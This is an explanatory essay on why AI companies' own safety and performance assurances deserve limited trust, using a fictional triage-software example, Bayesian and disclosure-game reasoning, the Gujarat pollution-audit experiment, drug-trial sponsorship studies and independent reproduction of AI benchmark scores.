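# Why a company's own assurances about its AI carry limited weight with courts, regulators and acquirers

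## What is an AI assurance claim, and who relies on it?

An AI assurance claim is a statement that an AI system, or the company that makes it, meets some standard of safety, fairness, security or legality. Companies make these claims on product pages, in contracts, in letters to regulators and in system cards, the documents in which developers report their own and others' tests of a model at release. Not all claims come with evidence, and the evidence often comes from tests that the company's own staff designed, ran and wrote up. A claim supported this way is called a self-produced or first-party assurance.

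Courts, regulators and acquirers (buyers of all or part of a business) must decide how far to believe these statements, as must the hospitals, banks and insurers that use or cover the systems. They can seldom check for themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They add that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Several of them work at bodies that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

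*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposes giving auditors secure access to private information so that they can judge whether a developer's statements about safety, security, privacy and fairness are accurate. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the government on technology policy, published *Independent Evaluations*. Its list of what an audit should cover starts with whether the system suits its purpose and whether it performs "as claimed".

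### The claim, the evidence and the argument between them

A fictional company sells software that ranks hospital patients by urgency, so that nurses see the sickest first. The company's claim is that its software misses fewer than 1 urgent case in 100. The evidence might be a test in which the company ran the software on the records of 1,000 patients who had turned out to be urgent cases, and the software ranked 4 of them too low.

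Four in 1,000 is well under 1 in 100, but it establishes the claim only if the doctors correctly labelled the 1,000 cases as urgent, the patients in the test resemble those at the next hospital, the company sells the same version it tested, and it reported all of its tests, not only the best one. The figure also depends on what counts as a miss. The software only ranks patients, so somebody has to choose a cutoff in the ranking and count the urgent patients who fall below it. If the company sets the cutoff near the bottom, the software will miss almost nobody, but nurses will learn almost nothing from the result. The figure of 4 in 1,000 can be correct even if the argument fails at any of these points.

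The size of the test matters too. Missing 4 of 1,000 urgent cases is stronger evidence for the company's claim than a perfect score on 100 cases would have been. Software that misses 1% of urgent cases, and so falls short of the claim, would still catch every case in a 100-case test about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is 0.366). It would miss 4 or fewer in 1,000 only about 3% of the time.

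A safety case sets out a developer's claim together with the evidence and argument for it. Brundage and colleagues define safety cases as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify a system's safety. A sales page makes the claim without giving the evidence or argument.

An assessor can confirm that a claim about past events or results is true, but can confirm only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the standard vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, calls the first verification and the second validation. For example, an assessor can verify from the records that the software ranked 4 of 1,000 patients too low, but can only validate the claim that it will miss fewer than 1 in 100 at a hospital that has not yet installed it.

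### First, second and third parties

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses something it provides. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in it, as when a hospital tests triage software on its own old records before buying. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

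A consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the report carries the consultant's name. Owners and investors are also first parties, so an investor that buys the triage company and then tests the software is testing its own product. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent the interests of users.

Writers on AI audits use terms for auditors inconsistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits under EU law, classes a firm that the developer hires as a second party, and only a body with no contract with the developer as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the access that auditors need, uses "external" for an independent auditor that the company hired and "third-party" for an auditor that it did not hire.

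| Who tests the triage software | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | First party | First party | Internal |
| A consultant under the company's control | First party | Second party | External, if independent at all |
| A laboratory that the company pays but does not control | Third party | Second party | External |
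| A consumer-protection regulator | Second party | Third party | Third party |
| A journalist with no contract | Third party | Third party | Third party |

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) also notes that some people would call a hired consultant a third party, while others would deny that the consultant provides external oversight, because of who pays. It adds that the work of journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. So "third-party tested" on the triage company's web page may mean tested by a university group the company has never paid or by a firm it pays. The ISO/IEC sense is the most useful for weighing evidence because it depends on control. It defines a third-party assessment as one by a body separate from both the maker and its customers. Whether the maker paid for the assessment is a separate question.

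### Audits, attestations and certificates

An audit is an investigation. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the auditor gathers relevant information about something and evaluates it objectively to find out how far it meets requirements. Those requirements must be set before the audit starts. An attestation is a statement that the requirements have been met, and it can follow only if the audit finds that they have.

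In strict ISO/IEC usage, an attestation is called a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if a third party does. "Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in that usage, though it is the everyday term for a maker's formal declaration, based on its own assessment, that its product meets legal or technical requirements. Using one word for both is unfortunate because someone who sees a product described as "certified" can't tell whether a third party issued the attestation. Even a third-party certificate has limits. Under the standard, a statement of conformity gives no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself, and it covers only what is within its scope.

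### What the company could show

Someone who doubts the figure of 1 in 100 might get any of the following from the triage company.

- A web page. This is the bare claim. It commits the company in public, which is worth something, but it leaves out the patients, the hospitals and the line that separates a miss from a catch.
- A system card. It gives results in summary, and the company chose what went into it. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards often cite outside benchmarks and findings too, so one card can mix first-party and third-party evidence, and the reader has to separate them line by line.
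- An internal test report. This may be the most detailed document of all, with the protocol, the case list and the misses. NTIA grants that a company's own assessment benefits from its access to the relevant material, and in 2024 it judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. But companies often keep them private.
- An outside report. Somebody else ran the test, though perhaps on the company's terms: Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who open up non-public information can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of what the assessor does with it.
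- A certificate. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the International Accreditation Forum, people most often associate certification with management-system standards such as ISO 9001. A certificate of that kind tells the hospital that the company runs its processes in an orderly way. It has no bearing on the miss rate, or only a very indirect one.

All five go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. If the triage company ships an update in March, a careful outside report from January describes a product it no longer sells. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how far a sceptic can rely on a given audit.

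### What courts, regulators and acquirers decide

A court decides a dispute about the past. If a patient dies after the software ranked her low and her family sues, the court wants to know how one version of the software worked in one hospital on one date, and what the company knew when it made its claim. In an ordinary US civil case, the party with the burden of proof, here mostly the family, has to persuade the jury that its case is "more probably true than not true", in the words of the Ninth Circuit's *Manual of Model Civil Jury Instructions*, which federal judges in the western states use. The company would use its assurance as evidence in its defence.

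An assurance claim offered as evidence in court has to pass through two stages, admissibility and weight. Admissibility is whether the court will consider the evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence influences the person who decides. Under the Ninth Circuit instructions, the judge rules on objections and jurors must ignore whatever the judge excludes, but the jurors alone decide what the remaining evidence is worth. They may believe all, part or none of what a witness says, and one of the things they may consider is the witness's interest in the outcome. An engineer who ran the company's test can therefore testify, but jurors may take into account that the company pays her. English law makes the same division in its statute on hearsay (a statement from outside the proceedings that a party offers as proof of what it says). Under the *Civil Evidence Act 1995*, a judge has to estimate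 the weight "(if any)" of such a statement, so an admissible statement may be given no weight. The judge does this partly by asking whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent.

A regulator decides whether to permit the software and whether to punish the company. The decision to permit covers future use in every hospital that might buy the software, including hospitals whose patients are very unlike those in the company's test. In deciding whether to punish, the regulator considers the company's past conduct in general more than one patient's death. A regulator can also specify in advance what form the evidence must take and who must produce it, which a court mostly cannot do.

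An acquirer can decide whether to buy, and at what price, without settling whether the claim is true. Suppose the triage company is worth $100 million if its software misses fewer than 1 urgent case in 100, and $40 million if it doesn't, since hospitals would cancel and families would sue. A buyer who is 80% confident in the claim should pay at most $88 million, and one who is 60% confident should pay at most $76 million. Because each ten points of confidence adds $6 million to that limit, the buyer has a reason to pay for better evidence and the seller has a reason to supply evidence that looks good.

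These differences affect how useful the same document is to each party. An internal test report from 2024 may be just what a court needs if the patient died in 2024. A regulator will ask for tests on the current version and at other kinds of hospital. For an acquirer, the report is mainly a clue to next year's sales and future lawsuits. If the evidence is thin, an acquirer can walk away and a regulator can ask for more, but a court has to rule for one side on the evidence the parties have presented.

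### Independence and neutrality

All of these audiences care about who vouches for the evidence, and they tend to use one word for this, "independent", which covers two properties. Independence means the assessor does not depend on the assessed party for pay, access, future work or permission to publish. Neutrality means the assessor has no stake in the answer and the method could have produced either answer. The 2020 edition of the ISO/IEC standard added a similar pair of terms, "independence" and "impartiality", but it defines independence only as freedom from another's control or authority. A laboratory that depends on the triage company's fees could meet that definition. Its fear of losing the next contract would come under impartiality, which the standard explains as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest.

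An assessor can be independent of a company and still have a stake in the result. For example, a competing maker of triage software might test a company's product and announce that it misses 3 urgent cases in 100. The company has no control over the competitor's laboratory, but the competitor chose the cases and would gain from a bad result. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies, the outside assessors that check certain high-risk AI systems, to be independent of the provider's competitors as well as of the provider.

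The reverse case is a well-protected internal auditor. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a common scheme of corporate risk management to AI companies. Internal audit is the "third line" in this scheme. It checks the work of the risk managers, who check the product teams, and gives the board independent and objective information. Such an auditor at the triage company might have a salary that does not vary with sales and a manager who cannot dismiss her without the board's consent. She might draw patient records at random and publish her pass mark inside the company before she starts. She may well be neutral, but even if she is independent of the product teams, she is not independent of the company, because it employs her and decides whether anyone outside reads her report.

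Outsiders may distrust a company's internal auditor even when she is right. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites research finding that outside stakeholders and the general public do not see internal audits as credible and independent. That is evidence about how internal audits are perceived, not about whether they are accurate. The paper is too generous to external audits when it treats them as producing objective reports. Its list of external auditors includes government bodies and audit firms, and a firm may want the AI maker's business again next year.

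Neutrality depends partly on method, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't show in anyone's finances. A university team with no money from the triage company and no opinion about its product could run the software on 1,000 cases and report the result honestly. But if the company supplied the cases and picked ones that the software already ranked correctly, the software would be bound to do well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, instead of only validating the approach a company has already picked.

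## Why does a favourable claim from an interested party prove little?

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's triage software misses fewer than 1 urgent case in 100. The company then announces that the software meets that standard. This should raise the hospital's confidence only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to make the announcement if the claim were false. If the company would have made it either way, the hospital should still put the chance at 70%.

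### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a favourable claim proves. It is easiest to use with odds. A 70% chance is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33.

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls evidence neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. Neutral evidence has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds that the claim is true.

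Suppose a company would announce that its triage software is "safe" with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.80 if it were false. The announcement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Odds of 2.33, a 70% chance, would rise to 2.77, a 73% chance. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for triage software.

| What the hospital hears | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 70% |
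|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says "safe" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 73% |
| A competent, independent assessor passes the software | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 91% |
| A captured assessor passes it | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 76% |
| The company admits that it falls short | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 37% |

Suppose that of 1,000 companies like this one, 700 have software that meets the claim and 300 don't. If 665 of the 700 announce that their software is "safe", and so do 240 of the 300, then 665 of the 905 announcements (73%) are true. The announcement therefore raises the probability that the claim is true only from 70% to 73%. A hospital that gives it little weight isn't accusing the company of lying, because it already thought the claim was probably true.

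The competent assessor fails one sound product in ten, so it is harder on good software than the company is. Its verdict is worth more because it passes only 60 of the 300 bad products. Independence alone isn't enough, since an independent assessor who passed half of all products regardless of quality would have a ratio of 1. A captured assessor, one who depends on the company's goodwill, passes 210 of the 300 bad products, and its report raises confidence only three points above what the company's own word would have produced. Researchers can measure how far payment shifts real assessors in this direction.

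An admission of failure changes the hospital's view of the software much more than an announcement of success, because companies rarely admit failure. Only 95 of the 1,000 would, and 60 of those have software that falls short.

The figure most open to dispute is the 0.80, the probability that a company with bad software would announce "safe" anyway. If that probability were only 0.20, the company's word would be slightly stronger evidence than the competent assessor's. Sincerity doesn't raise the ratio much, even though most people who run such businesses probably believe what they say, because the 0.80 includes honest mistakes as well as lies. A company that tested its software badly and believes the result will announce "safe" just as readily as one that knows its software is unsafe.

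Repeating the claim adds little evidence, because a company that makes it once will usually make it everywhere. If the claim appears on the company's web page, in its system card, in a sales contract, in a press release and in a letter to a regulator, a reader who multiplied by 1.19 for each of the five would reach 85%. That is too high, because the four repeats are nearly neutral. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, but argues that this gets harder if a developer's model card, usage policy and licence must all agree. That seems optimistic when the same developer writes all three. Agreement adds something where one of the documents exposes the company to a loss if the claim is false, as a contract can. The paper also recommends third-party audits alongside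 the documents.

### Publishing the best of several tests

A company can support its claim with real test results and still provide weak evidence. Suppose it claims that its software misses at most 1% of urgent cases, when the true rate is 2%. If the company chooses a single test of 200 urgent cases in advance, the software will miss at most one case about 9% of the time. If it runs five such tests, each on a fresh set of 200 patients, at least one will come out that well about 37% of the time (the chance that none does is 0.911⁵, or about 0.63). If the company then publishes only that test, every figure will be correct, but the software will look safer than it is.

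Publishing only the best of several tests greatly reduces the likelihood ratio. Assume for simplicity that the software misses either 0.5% of urgent cases, and so meets the claim, or 2%. In a single pre-chosen test, the better software has about a 74% chance of showing at most one miss, and the worse software about a 9% chance. The ratio is therefore about 8, which raises the hospital's confidence from 70% to 95%. Over five tests, the better software is almost certain to produce such a result at least once, but the ratio falls to 2.7 and the hospital's confidence should rise only to 86%. Over twenty tests, the worse software has an 85% chance of producing one, so the ratio is about 1.2 and the published test is worth no more than the company's unsupported claim. A hospital that sees only the published test and assumes it was the only one will still raise its confidence to 95%.

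Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers from different AI models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Unlike the triage software in the five tests, these versions differed from one another, so the top scorer may have been partly better and partly lucky. Using simulations and an experiment on the leaderboard, the researchers showed that picking the best of many versions raises scores. Several of them work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score once a developer has submitted a model.

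Readers can correct for selection if they know how much there was to select from. In one version of Milgrom's model, a salesman has a fixed number of checkable facts about his product, and the buyer knows how many there are but can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that every fact he hasn't heard is no better than the worst one he has, and is not fooled. The hospital can't make this correction because it doesn't know whether the company ran one test or twenty.

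A developer can also decide what will count as a bad result before it runs the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological knowledge, found that their practices varied considerably. It recommends that developers publish in advance examples of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than they expect. This would stop a developer from changing the pass mark afterwards, but wouldn't reveal tests it never mentioned.

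### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it is free, nobody can check it and the sender faces no penalty if it is false. A company's statement on its web page that "our system is safe" comes close. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender has information that a receiver lacks and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reports only a broad range in which the true value lies.

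Suppose the triage software's quality is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The hospital wants to rely on the software exactly as much as the score warrants, and the company wants the hospital to rely on it 10 points more. The company can't credibly report exact scores, because if the hospital believed them, a company whose software scored 40 would report 50. The hospital would learn to subtract 10, and the company would then report 60.

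The company can, however, credibly say "low" for scores under 30 and "high" for the rest. The hospital then relies on the software at 15, the middle of the lower range, when it hears "low", and at 65 when it hears "high". A company with a score of exactly 30 wants a reliance of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Companies with lower scores prefer 15 and companies with higher scores prefer 65, so none of them gains by using the wrong word. If the company wanted 20 extra points of reliance, "low" would cover only scores under 10. At 25 extra points or more, no such division is possible and the hospital learns nothing from the company's claims. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that one party can convey more information to another when their preferences are more alike.

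Most sellers are in a worse position than the company in this example, because they want buyers to rely on their software as much as possible, whatever its score. A company with a score of 5 and a company with a score of 95 would both choose the words that most raised the hospital's confidence, so the hospital can't tell them apart by what they say. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study senders who always want to push the reader's belief in one direction, and note that cheap talk cannot influence the reader in equilibrium. On this theory the ratio for "safe" is exactly 1. The illustrative 1.19 is slightly higher because some companies with bad software would hesitate to make the claim, out of conscience or fear of being sued.

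### Why silence should count against a company

The theory changes when the company can prove what it says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers will open the box. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more.

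If every company in the triage business knows its miss rate and can prove it for free, the company with the lowest rate will publish. The average among the silent companies is then worse, so the next best has a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom reaches the same result with his salesman, who does best by disclosing everything when the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable. Grossman's argument holds even for a single seller with no competitors whose customers deal with him only once.

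A company's favourable claim needs to be one that somebody can check to carry much weight. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a third party can easily confirm, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy, which nobody can confirm. "Missed 4 of 1,000 urgent cases at these three hospitals" is like the diamond's weight, provided an outsider can see the records. "Safe" and "responsible" are more like the promise of happiness. So a company that has good test results but describes its AI only in such words gives a hospital reason to be suspicious.

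It also needs a reader who draws the inference. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that one interested party is enough to bring out the facts if the reader is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences. A less capable reader may need help from parties with opposite interests. Put simply, a related result by Gentzkow and Kamenica is that everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. In the triage case, a rival company would want a bad miss rate known, but this helps only if the rival can get the evidence. A court comes closer to the ideal because it has two opposed parties and rules for obtaining documents.

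Some readers don't penalise silence enough. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of company earnings forecasts, models a stock market in which investors treat a firm's silence as better news than it is. In the model, firms then face less pressure to disclose, so they disclose less.

### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Even a careful reader has trouble interpreting a company's silence if the company might have nothing to report. Kartik and colleagues trace this idea to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. If the manager may not have a forecast, investors can't assume that silence means the worst possible news.

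In the triage case, suppose the hospital thinks that 60% of companies have tested their software properly, that a proper test settles whether the claim is true, and that companies publish only good results. Out of 1,000 companies, 400 have no test, but 280 of those have sound software. Another 180 have tested and are hiding a bad result. So 280 of the 580 silent companies have sound software, and the hospital's confidence in a silent company is 48%. That confidence would be 10% if the hospital thought 95% of companies had tested, and 65% if it thought only 20% had. At 65%, a company with a bad result would lose very little by staying silent.

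Real test results vary by degree, and Kartik and colleagues find a cutoff for which ones a company discloses. If disclosure is free, the company publishes any result that leaves a better impression than silence would, and hides the rest. When the company is silent, a reader's estimate of the product is a weighted average of their initial estimate and the average hidden result, with more weight on the hidden results the likelier it is that the company has run tests. A company with a bad product therefore benefits if outsiders don't know how much testing it does, and may prefer not to run a revealing test at all. Outsiders can again infer a bad result from silence if they can find out that a test took place, even without seeing the result.

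Late disclosure can show that a company already had the evidence. According to Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), if investors learn bad news from elsewhere and managers then reveal that things are not as bad as feared, investors can tell that the managers were withholding information.

A company may also stay quiet because publishing a test takes staff time and may show rivals how the product works. Kartik and colleagues note that a fixed cost of disclosure is enough to rule out full disclosure, since a company only slightly better than the worst gains almost nothing by proving it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers costs that differ between companies, and finds that full disclosure can still occur if no company's cost exceeds what it gains by not being thought the worst. Expense is therefore a plausible excuse for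 a company with mediocre results, but a weak one for a company that claims excellent results and has a large contract at stake.

Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosing evidence costs money, adding interested parties can leave the reader worse off, even if the parties want opposite things. Each party expects the others' evidence to move the reader partway towards the truth, so it has less reason to pay to publish its own. When hiding evidence costs money instead, adding parties makes them all disclose more.

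### Statements that cost something

A company can make its claims more credible by arranging to lose something if they are wrong. Signalling theory, which began with the economist Michael Spence's work on education, explains when this works. In Spence's account, talented workers get more schooling than others to show employers that they are talented. The signal works because schooling is easier for them. If it were equally easy for everyone, all workers would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Safety advertising fails this test because a company with bad software can buy the same advertisements.

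A warranty can make a favourable claim more credible, because a company whose product falls short expects to pay more under it. Suppose a company claims that its triage software misses at most 1 in 100 urgent cases, and offers to pay a hospital $50,000 for every miss beyond that. The hospital sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, so the limit is 50 misses. Software that misses 0.5% will miss about 25, and the company will almost certainly pay nothing. Software that misses 2% will miss about 100, and the company will owe about $2.5 million. If the contract brings in a profit of $1 million before any payouts, a company that expects a 2% miss rate would lose money by making the offer. Grossman shows that a warranty can stand in for claims that are too expensive to check, as long as both sides can see afterwards whether the product failed. He assumes that the buyer can't influence the failures.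 The hospital could cause more misses by letting untrained staff use the software, so a real contract would have to say how nurses must use it and who decides what counts as a miss.

Penalties for false statements affect the same figures. Suppose fear of a fine or a lawsuit cut the share of bad companies that say "safe" from 0.80 to 0.30, and made some good ones cautious too, lowering their share from 0.95 to 0.90. The ratio would be 3, and the hospital's confidence would rise from 70% to 88%, even though the company's own staff had run all the tests. But the penalty has to be large enough, and detection likely enough, to outweigh the gain from lying. A $10 million fine with a 5% chance of discovery costs a liar $500,000 on average, which is less than a $1 million profit from the lie. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) combines free messages with ones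 that are costly to falsify, and finds that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, the model becomes almost indistinguishable from pure cheap talk.

A regulator can also make hiding a bad result less attractive by fining companies that fail to report it. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road-safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

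Some evidence is expensive to produce only for a company that didn't do what it says it did. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models legal proceedings in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party behaved. In the model, the legal system can use that difference to deter bad behaviour even if the evidence can be faked. A triage company that reviewed its misses every week for two years can hand over a hundred dated reviews at little expense, while a company that did no reviews would have to invent them, along with matching patient records, and find staff who will vouch for them.

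All of these devices work best for frequent failures that the company can afford to pay for. A company worth $100 million can credibly promise to pay for missed patients, because the hospital will see the misses within months and the company can cover the bill. Its promise to pay for a rare failure that does $10 billion of damage isn't credible, because the most it can lose is $100 million. If the failure is unlikely enough, a company that had never tested for it would sign the same warranty.

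## How much do findings depend on who does the testing?

To measure how much findings depend on the tester, researchers need two findings about the same thing, one from a tester with a stake in the result and one from a tester without. They have collected such pairs for factory pollution and for some AI models. For drugs, they have mostly had to compare company-funded trials with trials that had other funding.

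### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

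The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

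The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system, which had four parts, and left the other 240 in the usual one.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
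- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. They arrived unannounced and sampled the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the usual system, whose auditors had not been told this could happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured.

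Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that range. The researchers concluded that auditors were making up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the re-check readings were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings at the same plants. The reform cut this gap of 29 percentage points by about 80%, to roughly 5 points.

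These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a real assessor, if we assume that auditors never failed a reading that was truly within the limit. Auditors chosen by the plants passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, so a pass was only about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one over it. A pass should therefore have raised the regulator's confidence that a reading was within the limit from 56% to 66%. Under the reform, auditors passed about 14% of the readings that were over the limit, so the ratio was about 7, and a pass was right about 92% of the time.

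The reform changed how firms reported, rather than attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each of these firms with itself. Over the two years, firms that worked under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reform.

Average pollution was also lower at the reformed plants, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few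 very dirty plants in the comparison group affect the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Because every reformed plant got the same package, the experiment shows only the package's combined effect. The researchers say they had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones.

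Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling through the first year. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the bonus separately from the other three parts, so they have to assume that nothing else changed at the reformed plants at the same time.

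The researchers also found what they call tentative evidence that re-checks alone make audits more accurate. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants in the usual system, though not at reformed plants. These firms may have just learned that re-checks could happen under the usual system too.

So the experiment doesn't show that changing who pays is enough. It also lasted only two years and covered one kind of audit in one state. The researchers warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began colluding with auditors, and that firms with a strong reputation to protect might behave better than those in the experiment.

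### Drug trials that companies pay for

Drug trials are too expensive for others to repeat within weeks, so researchers compare large numbers of trials by who funded them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

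Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions matched their own results less often, so part of the difference seems to arise when researchers summarise their findings. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

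Lundh and colleagues checked the trials for standard signs of bias, such as assigning patients to treatments improperly, losing track of too many of them, or leaving out some of the outcomes measured. Sponsored studies were no worse on these, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who graded each trial against the usual checklist would therefore have rated the sponsored ones at least as highly and missed the tilt in favor of the sponsor.

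Sponsors can also influence a result through the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions, according to a news report on the review in Medical Xpress (2017). For example, a company can run a flawless trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug. Similarly, a triage company could choose test cases that its software already ranks correctly.

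Another, more innocent explanation is that companies may pay for large trials mainly when earlier results suggest they will succeed. The comparison can't rule this out because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, the way the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. Lundh and colleagues still conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

The pattern has continued in later trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials among the most cited of those years. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol wasn't clearly linked to fewer favourable results, which appeared in 90% of the trials that published it and 84% of those that didn't.

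### AI scores that outsiders can reproduce

AI developers usually cite scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to support claims about what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
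|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average about 1 point higher. That may be chance or a slight bias, and Epoch AI's margin of error is too wide to tell which. Either way, the gap is far smaller than the 29 points in Gujarat.

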